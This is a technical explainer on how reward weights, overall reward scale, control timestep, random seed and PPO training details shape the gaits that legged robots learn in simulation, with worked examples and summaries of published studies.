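# How reward weights, reward scale, timestep and random seed change the gaits that legged robots learn

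## How a gait is learned from a weighted sum of rewards

A gait is the repeating pattern in which an animal's or legged robot's feet touch and leave the ground. A trotting dog moves diagonal pairs of legs together, while a pacing camel swings both left legs and then both right. Many legged robots now learn their gaits through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to collect more. An engineer writes the reward as a sum of quantities such as speed error and motor torque, each multiplied by a number called its weight. The engineer usually doesn't specify a gait. It develops during training, and it can change if the engineer alters a weight, changes the simulator's timing, or repeats the same run with different random numbers.

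### The training loop

Training takes place in simulation, where falls don't damage the robot. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues showed in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that one graphics card can simulate thousands of robots at once. They simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot, and trained a controller for stairs and slopes in under twenty minutes.

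Their code, legged_gym, is now outdated, but later projects keep much of its layout and many of its numerical settings. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes Nvidia's current framework, which offers a much wider choice of sensors and motor models than legged_gym. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made robot tasks for the MuJoCo physics engine. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) combines MuJoCo physics with Isaac Lab's way of assembling a task from separate terms.

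In all of them, every simulated robot runs the same policy, a neural network that maps what the robot senses to what its joints should do. On flat ground the input is typically 48 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the commanded speed, the joint angles and velocities, and the policy's previous output. The output for a quadruped is twelve numbers, one per joint. They set target angles:

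q_des = q_default + k · a

Here a is the network's output, q_default is the standing pose and k is a fixed scale. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then converts the target into a torque:

τ = k_p (q_des − q) − k_d q̇

Each joint behaves like a damped spring whose rest position the policy keeps moving. *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (Zhang, Heim and colleagues, 2024) used a stiffness of k_p = 20 N·m/rad on the MIT Mini Cheetah, so a target 0.1 rad from the current angle produces a spring torque of 2 N·m. The joints of a leg that carries weight may never reach their targets.

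The simulation uses two timesteps. The physics step is the time by which the simulator advances the equations of motion in each update, and the control step is the time between two decisions of the policy. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, the settings file of a project with the legged_gym layout, has a physics step of 0.005 s and a "decimation", or number of physics steps per control step, of 4. The policy therefore acts every 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 s, or 50 times a second. Between decisions, the target stays fixed while the controller recomputes the torque at each physics step. Rudin and colleagues wanted as few physics steps per control step as possible, since each takes computing time, but they used four because their model of ANYmal's motors became unstable with fewer.

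The reward is computed once per control step. In each step, mjlab applies the action, runs the physics steps, checks whether the robot has fallen, computes the reward, and resets the robots that need it. If a foot taps the ground and lifts again within the 0.02 s control step, the reward calculation can miss the contact unless the contact sensor keeps a short history.

After 24 control steps, about half a second of simulated time, the learning algorithm updates the policy. That algorithm is nearly always proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, call the de facto standard for legged robots, in a paper that adapts a rival, Soft Actor-Critic, to the same job. PPO tries to maximise the discounted return,

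G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is commonly 0.99. At 50 control steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 0.61 of its face value and a reward two seconds away for 0.37. A second network, the critic, estimates the return V that the robot can expect from its present state s. After each action PPO compares what happened with that estimate:

δ = r + γ V(s_next) − V(s)

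PPO makes an action more likely in similar states if δ is positive, meaning the action turned out better than expected, and less likely if δ is negative. It blends the δ values of many successive steps, and its objective gives no further gain for shifting an action's probability beyond a set limit in one update, typically about 20 per cent. After each update, it discards the data and collects more. Rudin and colleagues ran 1,500 updates on 98,304 control steps each, or about 34 days of simulated walking.

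Early in training, the robot's movements vary mainly because of random noise in the policy's actions. With LeggedGym-Ex's defaults (a noise level of 1.0 and an action scale of 0.5), the joint targets scatter around the standing pose with a standard deviation of 0.5 rad, nearly 30 degrees. The first steps come from these random movements, and PPO refines whichever ones happen to earn more reward. This is one reason the final gait may not be the best one available.

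### The reward as a sum

At each control step the reward is

r = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

where each rᵢ is a reward term and wᵢ its weight. Terms with negative weights are penalties. Sabatini and colleagues took over reward functions that others had designed for PPO. This is what they list for three small quadrupeds from the Chinese maker Unitree (A1, Go1 and Go2), with one term added from their humanoids:

| Term | Formula | Weight |
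|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed tracking | exp(−‖c_xy − v_xy‖² / 0.25) | 1.5 |
| Turning-rate tracking | exp(−(c_z − ω_z)² / 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Vertical body speed | v_z² | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate | ‖ω_xy‖² | −0.05 |
| Joint torque | ‖τ‖² | −0.0002 |
| Joint acceleration | ‖q̈‖² | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate | ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | −0.01 |
| Foot air time | a measure of how long the feet stay up | 0.01 |
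| Termination | 1 if the robot has just failed, otherwise 0 | −200 (H1 and G1 humanoids only) |

In the first two rows, c is the command, v is the body's speed and ω is its rate of rotation. The bell-shaped function in these rows, called the tracking kernel, equals 1 for perfect tracking, 0.78 for an error of 0.25 m/s, 0.37 for 0.5 m/s and 0.02 for 1 m/s. A robot that is far too slow therefore gains almost no reward by speeding up slightly.

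The weights span almost seven orders of magnitude, mostly because the terms have different units. Suppose twelve joints each exert 10 N·m. The squared torques add up to 1,200, and the weight turns that into a penalty of 0.24. If the same joints each accelerate at 300 rad/s², the squares add up to about a million and the penalty is 0.27. Weights that differ by a factor of 800 thus produce similar penalties, and both are modest beside the 1.5 on offer for speed. (The same paper gives ANYmal a torque weight twenty times smaller, and most codebases also multiply every weight by the length of the control step.)

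In at least some versions, the foot air time term affects the gait more than you would expect from its small weight. Rudin and colleagues rewarded each foot for its time in the air minus 0.5 s, to encourage longer steps. A foot that swings for only 0.2 s gets −0.3, so the term penalizes every swing shorter than 0.5 s, and the robot can reduce the total penalty by stepping less often.

The quadrupeds need no separate penalty for falling, because a fall ends the episode and forfeits all later reward. This works only while the reward is positive. If the penalties outweigh the tracking terms early in training, each further step lowers the return, and falling quickly becomes the best strategy. To prevent this, MuJoCo Playground clips the total reward at zero, as LeggedGym-Ex does by default. However, clipping gives a step with a slightly negative total the same reward as one with a very negative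 total.

### Telling gaits apart

Showing that a reward weight changed a gait requires measuring the gait. The basic record is a contact diagram, which has one row per foot, filled in while that foot is on the ground. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) drew contact diagrams using pressure sensors in the feet of a real A1 robot. At a target speed of 0.375 m/s, the feet landed one at a time in the order right front, left rear, left front, right rear. At 0.9 m/s, diagonal pairs landed together.

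Most other measures summarise this diagram. The duty factor is the share of the stride (one full cycle) that a foot spends on the ground. Walking requires a duty factor above 0.5, according to *Work minimization accounts for footfall phasing in slow quadrupedal gaits*. Below 0.5, all the robot's feet may be in the air at times, but this also depends on how the fore and hind legs combine, according to *A Review of Biomechanical Gait Classification*.

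Phase offsets describe when the feet land relative to one another. Zhang and colleagues measure how long after the right front foot the left front, right hind and left hind feet land, as fractions of a stride. A perfect trot is then (0.5, 0.5, 0), a pace (0.5, 0, 0.5), and a bound, in which the front pair and the hind pair alternate, (0, 0.5, 0.5). In a pronk all four feet land at once, which gives (0, 0, 0). To classify a learned gait, they average the offsets over two strides and pick the nearest of these four ideals, or label the gait a transition if none is near enough. An evenly timed walk, with offsets of (0.5, 0.75, 0.25), lies just outside the threshold for all four, so this method would label it a transition even though it is a regular gait.

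Offsets alone don't determine the gait either. *Learning to Adapt through Bio-Inspired Gait Strategies for Versatile Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) defines a trot and a run with identical offsets. The trot has a period of 0.40 s (2.5 strides a second) and a duty factor, the fraction of the stride each foot spends on the ground, of 0.50. The run has a period of 0.30 s (3.3 strides a second) and a duty factor of 0.40. Changing a reward weight can therefore move a robot from one gait to the other without altering the order in which its feet land.

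The Froude number allows comparison between bodies of different size. It is v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. Animals of similar shape tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. Fu and colleagues measured 0.059 for their robot's walk, 0.316 for its trot and 1.110 for a bouncing gait at high speed. The figures for sheep at their gait transitions are 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10. The A1's hips are only about 0.27 m high, so 1 m/s is a fairly brisk pace for it. A horse with hips at 1.2 m would have to move at about 2.1 m/s to have the same Froude number.

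Cost of transport is the energy used divided by weight times distance. In simulation, Fu and colleagues' robot used 30.7 units of energy per metre when walking, 41.2 when trotting and 90.7 when bouncing. If these are joules, a 12 kg robot has costs of transport of roughly 0.26, 0.35 and 0.77. Such figures should be compared with care across papers, because researchers calculate energy differently. Fu and colleagues add up torque times joint velocity over the motors, so a motor that brakes offsets one that pushes. The power term in mjlab's *Rewards* documentation counts only positive power.

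### A reward that names no gait

No row of the Unitree table specifies which foot should move when. Most reward configurations also leave this out, so the gait depends on what the optimiser finds. Rudin and colleagues kept every gait-dependent element out of both the reward and the action space, and their policy still always converged to a trot. The trot often had flaws, such as a dragging leg or a body held unreasonably high or low, and they had to tune the reward weights before the policy was suitable for the real robot. Five years later, Bellegarda and Ijspeert noted in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) that a trot was still the usual outcome on flat ground.

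A fairly standard reward doesn't guarantee that a robot learns to use all four legs. Zhang and colleagues trained the Mini Cheetah with such a reward, ten policies per configuration. When they left out signals that indicate when each leg should swing, the policies often ran on two or three legs and dragged the others or held them in the air. The lack of an air-time term in their reward may partly explain this.

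The gait that emerges from training isn't necessarily a good one. Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained a single policy to execute eleven prescribed gaits, from a slow walk to a gallop, and compared them over seven terrains and four speeds. The trot used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations. A second policy, trained without a prescribed gait, used more energy than the best prescribed gait in most cases, and they conclude that unconstrained learning can get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve although a better one exists elsewhere. The comparison favours their conclusion somewhat, since it sets one policy against the best of eleven gaits, selected separately for each case. Training also rewarded the second policy mainly for tracking speed, so its higher energy use doesn't prove that it did badly on the reward it was trained to maximise. When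 they trained gait choice and leg control together, the policy typically settled on one gait and left the rest largely unexplored, which is more direct evidence that learning can get stuck.

Some designers reward the gait directly. For humanoids, MuJoCo Playground gives the policy a clock signal for each foot and rewards it for lifting the foot on schedule. Rudin and colleagues found that the two-legged robot Cassie would not walk properly until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

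Where the reward is silent about the gait, several other things decide it:

- the individual weights and their ratios
- the overall reward scale, a common factor on all the terms, and the learning algorithm that has to cope with it
- the length of the control step, and whether the code multiplies rewards by it
- the random seed, which fixes the initial network and the exploration noise
- the robot's body and motors, and the simulator's model of them

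## Changing one weight: gradual effects and sudden switches

Raising a single penalty weight little by little, with everything else fixed, can change a robot's motion gradually or suddenly, and the same reward arithmetic explains both. Often the robot moves as before, but with slightly lower torques or slightly less foot lift. In other cases, the trot gives way to a walk at a particular weight, or the robot stops moving altogether.

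### Two gaits with nearly equal rewards

Imagine a robot that can move in just two ways. Gait A follows the commanded speed closely and earns 0.95 per control step for tracking, but it runs up 1.00 of some penalised quantity, such as squared torque in convenient units. Gait B earns 0.90 for tracking and runs up 0.60. (With the usual tracking kernel, these figures correspond to speed errors of about 0.11 and 0.16 m/s.) If w is the size of the penalty weight, the rewards per step are

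A: 0.95 − 1.00 w
B: 0.90 − 0.60 w

and the two gaits tie where 0.05 = 0.40 w, at w = 0.125.

| Penalty weight w | Gait A | Gait B | Best gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.870 | A |
| 0.12 | 0.830 | 0.828 | A |
| 0.125 | 0.825 | 0.825 | tie |
| 0.13 | 0.820 | 0.822 | B |
| 0.20 | 0.750 | 0.780 | B |

Raising the weight from 0.12 to 0.13 switches the best gait and cuts the penalised quantity by 40 per cent, but lowers the best available reward by only 1 per cent, from 0.830 to 0.822. An engineer who watched only the total reward could easily miss the switch. On either side of it, the better gait leads by just 0.002 per step, or about a quarter of one per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are about a hundred times larger, but the percentage lead is the same.

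With more gaits to choose from, each gait's reward is still a straight line when plotted against w, with a slope set by how much of the penalised quantity that gait uses. The best available reward follows the upper edge of these lines. It changes continuously with w, but the behaviour can jump at each kink in the edge, where a different gait becomes the best. Real gaits also come in families: a trot can have longer or shorter steps and higher or lower feet. Within a family, the best member shifts smoothly as the weight changes, which produces gradual effects. A sudden switch occurs when, for example, the best walk starts to earn more reward than the best trot.

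One rule holds for any set of gaits. Let T be everything else a gait earns and P the penalised quantity. If gait 1 is best at weight w₁ and gait 2 is best at a larger weight w₂, then

T₁ − w₁P₁ ≥ T₂ − w₁P₂
T₂ − w₂P₂ ≥ T₁ − w₂P₁

Adding the two lines gives (w₂ − w₁)(P₁ − P₂) ≥ 0, so P₂ can't exceed P₁. In the best solution, raising the weight on a penalty never increases the thing it penalises, and raising the weight on a reward never decreases the thing it rewards. When a training experiment shows the opposite, the learning process or chance is responsible.

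PPO only refines what the robot is already doing, so a run that settles into gait B early can keep that gait at a weight of 0.10, where gait A is slightly better. The observed switch may therefore occur at a weight some distance from 0.125, and that weight may differ between runs.

Near-ties like this are common on real robot designs. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares learned policies that each use one fixed gait. At 1 m/s, the trot has a cost of transport of 0.98 and the pace 1.00. If energy use takes 0.3 off the reward at each step, the pace's reward is only 0.006 lower than the trot's, so an advantage for the pace of more than 0.006 in the other reward terms would reverse the order. The trot has the lowest cost of transport at 0.5 and 1 m/s, but the pronk has the lowest at 1.5 m/s (1.04 against 1.07 for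 the trot) and 2 m/s (1.08 against 1.16).

Bellegarda and Ijspeert counted gaits as tied if they came within 5 per cent of the best value, and ties were one reason they trained a second network to choose among their eleven gaits. That network sometimes switched rapidly between a bound and a half-bound, or between a bound and a gallop, apparently because the two were almost equally good. On fairly flat ground, it used a slow walk when trained to minimise power, a trot when trained to minimise body rotation, and an amble when trained to minimise joint acceleration. Ordinary reward functions penalise all three quantities, usually together, so raising the body-rotation penalty favours a different gait from raising the joint-acceleration penalty, although neither penalty is defined in terms of the feet.

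### When standing still pays better

Every robot can also stand still. Standing uses little torque and almost no power, so it avoids nearly every penalty. The tracking kernel still gives a motionless robot some reward, which at the common setting of sigma = 0.25 is exp(−v²/0.25), where v is the commanded speed.

| Commanded speed | Tracking reward for standing still | Extra reward for perfect tracking |
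|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.779 | 0.221 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.018 | 0.982 |

If walking incurs 0.7 per step in penalties, then at a command of 1 m/s the robot nets 0.3 by walking and 0.018 by standing. At 0.5 m/s walking still nets 0.3, but standing nets 0.368. A single policy trained on both commands can therefore walk at the faster command and stand at the slower one, with the same reward weights. Walking slowly usually incurs smaller penalties than walking fast, but the penalties on joint acceleration and action rate don't shrink to zero with the speed because the legs still have to swing.

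Below the threshold, a penalty's effect is gradual. If the penalty grows in proportion to speed, at 0.3 for each m/s, the best response is to travel about 0.04 m/s slower than commanded, because the kernel is nearly flat at its peak and a small error barely reduces the tracking reward. Tripling the penalty raises the shortfall to about 0.12 m/s. An engineer who saw only these small shortfalls would have little warning that a larger weight could stop the robot altogether.

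Obstacles make standing still relatively more rewarding, because a robot may fall when it tries to cross one. According to *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot trained with the exponential tracking reward alone never crosses the obstacle. Designers often add a reward for reaching a target position, but the system in that paper has no odometry, so it doesn't track how far it has travelled.

### Energy as the deciding term

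The best-known demonstration that one term can shape a gait comes from Fu and colleagues, whose A1 robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and bounced at 1.5 m/s. Their reward at each step was

r = −20 |v_x − v_target| − v_y² − ω_yaw² − 0.04 τ·q̇ + 20 v_target

Here v_x and v_y are forward and sideways speed, ω_yaw is the turning rate, and τ·q̇ is the motors' total mechanical power. The last term is a survival bonus for each step on which the robot has not fallen. Each target speed had its own policy, trained with the same weights. The fastest policy began with a gallop and changed after a few seconds to a bounce in which all four feet landed at about the same time and the robot spent roughly half of each cycle in the air.

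Under this formula, a motionless robot earns exactly zero, because it loses 20 v_target for its speed error, gains 20 v_target for surviving, and uses no power. A robot moving at the target speed earns 20 v_target − 0.04 × power, which is positive as long as it uses less than 500 J per metre. This limit is the same at every speed. The speed term is linear, unlike the bell-shaped kernel, so each extra 0.1 m/s adds 2 points however slow the robot is. In training, the robot first learned to stand still, at around epoch 500 of 15,000, and then began to move.

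When Fu and colleagues deleted the energy term, every policy tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, and one simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. If the reported energy figures are joules, the term had removed only about 6 per cent of the survival bonus for the walk, 8 per cent for the trot and 18 per cent for the bounce. Without it, any motion that holds the right speed gets much the same reward, so tapping scores about as well as a trot.

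Two of their other results suggest that the reward weights alone do not explain the gaits. The gaits emerged on gently bumpy ground. On perfectly flat ground, with the energy term still in place, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. The bumps forced the robot to lift its feet, which other designers encourage with a separate reward. When Fu and colleagues trained one policy on all speeds at once, it learned only the walk and the trot, and the robot trotted inefficiently at high speed. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning several gaits together. They did not vary the weight of 0.04, so their experiments show that the energy term matters but not at which values one gait replaces another.

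Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, did vary the weight. They wanted a single policy that would use an economical gait at every speed. Their reward was

R = (1/Z) [R_lin + 0.5 R_ang + α R_en]

R_lin and R_ang are the usual tracking kernels, and R_en = exp(−power/800) is a positive reward for using little power. For the four-legged ANYmal-C, they trained 11 policies with α between 0.5 and 4.5 at each of 16 speeds, from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s in steps of 0.1, for 176 runs in all. The robot stayed in place to save energy when α was too large, and moved in a wasteful, unnatural way when it was too small. At each speed they recorded the largest α that kept the tracking error below a fixed limit.

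That largest usable weight fell as speed rose. A value of 3.0 worked at 1 m/s, while at 2 m/s they used 0.9. Liang and colleagues link the trend to kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. A comparison with standing still gives much the same answer. In these runs they widened the kernel in step with the command (sigma = v²/3), so that a motionless robot earned exp(−3), or 0.05, at every speed, which removes the low-speed trap described above. A motionless robot also collects the whole energy reward α. Walking therefore pays only if

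α (1 − exp(−power/800)) < 0.95

At α = 3.0, moving earns more reward than standing only if the motors use less than about 305 W. A faster robot needs more power, so it reaches that limit sooner. When α is below 0.95, standing can't earn more than moving, however much power the robot uses. The value of 0.9 at 2 m/s is just below that threshold.

Liang and colleagues then trained their single policy with a weight that changes with the commanded speed, interpolated between the values they had found. At 0.5 m/s ANYmal-C walked with four separate footfalls, at 1 m/s it used something between a walk and a trot, and at 2 m/s it trotted. Policies with a constant weight did worse. With α = 0 the robot used orders of magnitude more energy, with 3.0 it tracked speed badly over the range, and with 0.9 it tracked well but used considerably more energy than the adaptive policy. (On the smaller Go1 robot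 the energy term was not enough by itself, and they added further penalties.)

The factor Z keeps the size of the reward similar across commands. Without it, the largest possible reward per step would be 4.5 with α = 3.0 but 2.4 with α = 0.9. Liang and colleagues found that this variation often made training unstable, so they recorded the final reward reached at each speed and divided by it. This helps the learning algorithm without changing which gait is best at any given speed, because the ratios between the reward terms stay the same.

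This study includes contact plots for the final policy, but it evaluated the sweep by tracking error. The 50 runs behind each plotted average appear to be repeated trials of a trained policy, so their spread doesn't measure how much a new training run would differ. Because weight and speed changed together, the walk at 0.5 m/s can't be attributed to the weight alone.

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the missing evidence. It reports contact patterns, uses 12 training seeds per variant, and compares training with and without an energy term while keeping everything else fixed. The researchers trained a Unitree Go2 on rough terrain with tracking kernels (weights 1.0 and 0.5, sigma 0.25). The energy term penalized mechanical power, and they raised its weight from zero to 0.008 over 12,000 training iterations. Limits on torque, joint speed and body tilt were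 not in the reward, but violating them could end the episode.

Without the energy penalty, the robot learned to bound and spent 22 to 26 per cent of the time with no foot on the ground. With it, the robot trotted. Cost of transport fell from 1.18 to 0.28, while the speed error rose only from 0.17 to 0.19 m/s. As in the two-gait example, the gaits had similar tracking but very different energy use. For a 15 kg robot moving at 1 m/s, these costs of transport correspond to roughly 174 W for the bound and 41 W for the trot. At the full penalty weight, the net reward per step would be about 0.1 for the bound, 1.2 for the trot and 0.5 for standing still. On the same figures, the switch from bound to trot would happen at a weight of roughly 0.0002, one fortieth of the full weight. This estimate is crude because the costs were measured on flat ground and the speed errors across all of the training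 terrain, but it suggests that having some energy penalty mattered far more here than its exact size.

Their sweep of the energy weight fits this reading. As the weight increased, cost of transport and the difficulty of the terrain the robot could handle both fell steadily, and the robot learned to move at every weight tested. But they report no contact patterns for the intermediate weights, so the weight at which bounding stops is unknown. Also, if some seeds switch gaits at a lower weight than others, the mean over seeds can change gradually even though each robot's gait changes abruptly.

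The effect of the energy weight also depended on the other limits used in training. Kordos and colleagues added limits on how long the feet stay in the air and how many touch the ground at once, like those other designers use to make gaits look natural. With the same energy penalty, the robot now kept a bounding gait, with a cost of transport of 0.43. None of the air-time thresholds they tried (0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 s) restored the energy-efficient trot. In another variant, they replaced the torque, speed and tilt limits with reward penalties that shared one weight. Of the weights 0.1, 10 and 50, only 10 produced a stable trot.

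Unlike the robots in the two earlier studies, theirs trotted at every speed and never walked. Kordos and colleagues suspect this is because they penalised power without dividing by the distance travelled. This can't be the whole explanation, since Fu and colleagues didn't divide by distance either and their robot walked at 0.375 m/s. Training a separate policy for each speed may have mattered as much.

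The usable range of weights looks narrower for two-legged robots. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall, to walk at 0.1 m/s. Their baseline was ordinary PPO with an energy penalty in the reward, and they tried nine penalty weights between −0.001 and −0.1, averaging results over ten seeds. Small weights saved no energy, and large ones made the robot unstable, with frequent falls. No weight gave a satisfactory trade-off between energy use and stability, and the gaits were often lopsided even though the reward included a separate term to encourage symmetry. The speed reward may be part of the problem. Its kernel is exp(−10 × error²), so at a command of 0.1 m/s a motionless robot earns 90 per cent of the full tracking reward. Most of the incentive to walk has to come from other terms, which reward lifting the feet to the right height and at the right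 time.

### Sweeping the other weights one at a time

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) reports the widest published set of single-weight sweeps. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, tuned the rewards for DHAV1, a twelve-joint quadruped, on rough ground. The agent ran more than 70 experiments in fourteen rounds, and in the later rounds it mostly changed one weight at a time, starting from the best setting so far.

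| Weight | Values tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for moving diagonal legs together | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | lowest speed error at 0.5, worse on both sides |
| Penalties on body height and tilt | −5, −7, −10, −12 | improvement up to −10, collapse at −12 |
| Penalty on uneven air time between feet | 0, −4, −5, −6, −7, −8 | best at −6, instability at the strongest values |
| Speed and turning rewards | 5 and 2.5, 7 and 3.5, 8 and 4 | highest total reward at 8 and 4, but a larger speed error than at 7 and 3.5 |

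One sweep of the height and tilt penalties produced both gradual and sudden effects. Each increase from −5 to −10 helped a little, but going to −12 ruined the policy. Even −10 did not always work. In an earlier round, the agent had set both penalties to −10 with a contact-force penalty of −0.1 and lower tracking weights than it used later, and every robot ended its episode by hitting the ground with its body. Four rounds later, the best configuration found up to that point also had both penalties at −10, and about 98 per cent of episodes ran to the end. By then the contact-force penalty was much weaker and the speed reward stronger.

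Early training is a plausible cause of the sudden switches. Before a robot has learned to stand, it tilts and sags badly, and heavy penalties can outweigh every other reward term. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) supports this explanation. It raised all penalties from zero to their final values during training, which made the outcome less sensitive to the exact values.

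Raising the tracking weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4 increased total reward from 153.4 to 174.1, but the speed error also grew, from 0.263 to 0.282 m/s. Almost all of the extra reward comes from the larger weights themselves. Tracking supplies nearly all of the reward, so an unchanged robot would score about 14 per cent more under the new weights, and the total rose by 13.5 per cent. The larger error is harder to explain, because a bigger weight on tracking can't make the best solution track worse overall. Perhaps turning improved at the expense of forward speed. If not, the learning process or chance must be responsible.

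The same reasoning applies to the diagonal-leg reward. Adding a term to the reward can't raise the combined total of the other terms in the best possible solution. Yet the speed error was lower with a weight of 0.5 than with none. If the difference is real, the term probably helps the search by steering the robot towards a working gait early in training, rather than improving the best possible solution.

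Differences of a few thousandths of a m/s in speed error could be chance, because Khandelwal and Gupta repeated the best setting several times but ran most of the others once. At an earlier stage, runs with weights of 1.0 and 0.5 reached errors of 0.27 and 0.271 m/s, which are effectively the same. Changing the air-time penalty from −4 to −6 reduced the error from 0.266 to 0.263 m/s. The simulator also hung frequently, which cut many runs short, and some points in the sweeps come from those runs.

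The study's main limitation is that it measured speed error and survival but includes no contact diagrams. Rewarding the robot for moving diagonal legs together in effect rewards trotting, but it is unknown whether the robot trotted with this weight at 0 or changed its gait at 2.5. Two configurations with the same speed error may produce quite different gaits.

### Removing or replacing a term

Some other experiments remove a term entirely. This is a cruder test than a sweep, but several of them describe the resulting movement. *SKATER* (2026) trains a humanoid on roller skates to swizzle, which means gliding the feet apart and together without lifting them. When the researchers removed the penalty on wheels slipping sideways along their axles, slip rose from 0.191 to 2.541 and the robot began to lift its feet and step. When they removed the symmetry reward, the robot shuffled with its feet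 barely clearing the ground, yet this version had the highest survival rate of all the variants in normal conditions.

*Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) describes a subtler change in a humanoid. With all the rewards, the robot took about 1.9 steps per second, close to a human rhythm. When either the foot-height reward or the reward that discourages stumbling was removed, it stepped faster and its feet struck the ground with sharp spikes of force.

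A reward term with a small weight can also specify the gait directly. *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a study of quadrupeds on ground that moves up and down, uses the same reward for every gait except for a symmetry penalty. This penalty has a weight of 0.5, compared with 30 for the body-height penalty. Different versions of the symmetry penalty produce a trot, a pace or a bound, and a fourth configuration omits it and lets the gait develop freely.

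Many comparisons change several weights at once, which makes the cause of any difference hard to isolate. *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot* (Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues, 2023) compares three sets of weights for training a simulated humanoid: one that rewarded only the imitation of a precomputed walk, one that mixed imitation with the usual terms, and one with no imitation reward. Fifty-one people rated how natural the gaits looked, with medians of 4.0, 3.6 and 2.3 out of 5, respectively. The gaits that looked less natural resisted pushes better, with 25, 29 and 58 per cent of the robots recovering after a sideways shove.

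That looks like a gradual trade between appearance and robustness. However, between the mixed set and the one without imitation, the speed-tracking weight also fell from 1.5 to 0.4 and the action-rate penalty became six times weaker. While tuning the mixed set, Chaikovskaya and colleagues found an effect early in training that a comparison of finished gaits would miss. If the imitation weight was too low, the robot quickly learned to collect the speed reward with its own gait, and its imitation score then stopped rising. They therefore adjusted the weights until the imitation and speed rewards contributed about equally throughout training.

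## Overall reward scale and the choice of learning algorithm

Raising one weight changes the ratios between the reward terms, but multiplying every weight by the same positive number c keeps them, so the best gait stays the same. If every reward r becomes c·r, the discounted return becomes

c r₀ + γ c r₁ + γ² c r₂ + … = c G

Multiplying every reward weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the policy that ranked first still ranks first. In the two-gait example, at a penalty weight of 0.13, gait B earned a reward of 0.822 per step and gait A earned 0.820. With every weight ten times larger, B earns 8.22 and A earns 8.20.

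The factor has to multiply every term. Multiplying a humanoid's other weights by ten but leaving the −200 for falling unchanged makes the fall penalty ten times smaller relative to the other terms. Clipping the total reward at zero doesn't interfere with scaling, because max(0, c·r) equals c·max(0, r) for positive c. Adding a constant can, however, make a more cautious gait the best one, because an extra 0.5 per step rewards the robot for staying upright.

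This applies to the best policy, but training may produce a different one. Learning algorithms contain constants that don't scale with the reward, such as a limit on gradient size, so c affects training wherever a reward or return is combined or compared with one of these constants.

### How scale enters PPO

Many robotics projects use the PPO implementation in RSL-RL, a library that works with Isaac Lab, MuJoCo Playground and the Genesis simulator (*RSL-RL*, 2025). PPO blends δ values to compute an advantage for each action. By default, according to RSL-RL's *Configuration* page, the library normalises the advantages over all the data collected since the last update by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the rewards and the critic's estimates are both multiplied by c, so are the advantages and their standard deviation, and c cancels. The policy's part of the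 loss is therefore the same at any reward scale. The trade-off with PPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the actions random, doesn't change either, because the normalised advantages always have a standard size.

The scale c cancels only once the critic has learned it. A new critic outputs small random numbers. If c is so small that the rewards are smaller than these outputs, differences between the outputs dominate δ. Normalising magnifies those differences to the standard size, so the first policy updates are mostly noise.

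A large c causes problems for the critic's loss, which is the squared difference between its estimate V and the return R seen in the data. When V and R are both c times larger, the loss is c² times larger. The gradient of the loss is 2(V − R) times the gradient of V. At the start of training, the loss gradient grows in proportion to c, because the network is the same at every reward scale. Later it grows faster, because larger outputs require larger weights in the critic.

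Zeeklog's *四足机器人强化学习* ("Reinforcement learning for quadruped robots") reprints the PPO code from RSL-RL version 1.0.2, which shows how the critic's gradient can reach the policy. The code adds the policy loss, the critic loss and the entropy bonus into one total, computes the gradients for both networks, and limits their combined norm, the length of all the gradients taken as one long vector, to 1.0. As rl4burn's *Global Gradient Clipping* page explains, this kind of limit scales every gradient by the same factor. Suppose that at c = 1 the policy network's gradient has a norm of 0.3 and the critic's has a norm of 0.5:

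| c | Critic gradient | Combined norm | Scaling factor | Policy gradient after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 (no limit needed) | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.01 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 50.0 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

The policy's steps shrink much less than the last column suggests, because the optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. This would almost completely undo a steady fiftyfold reduction, but the reduction varies between batches. Batches in which the critic is badly wrong are scaled by the smallest factor, so they affect the policy least. When the critic's errors shrink after the first phase of training, the policy's gradients grow back while Adam's average still reflects the old, smaller ones, and the steps are too large for a while. With Adam's usual settings, that average covers roughly the last thousand steps, or fifty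 iterations at RSL-RL's default of 20 steps per iteration.

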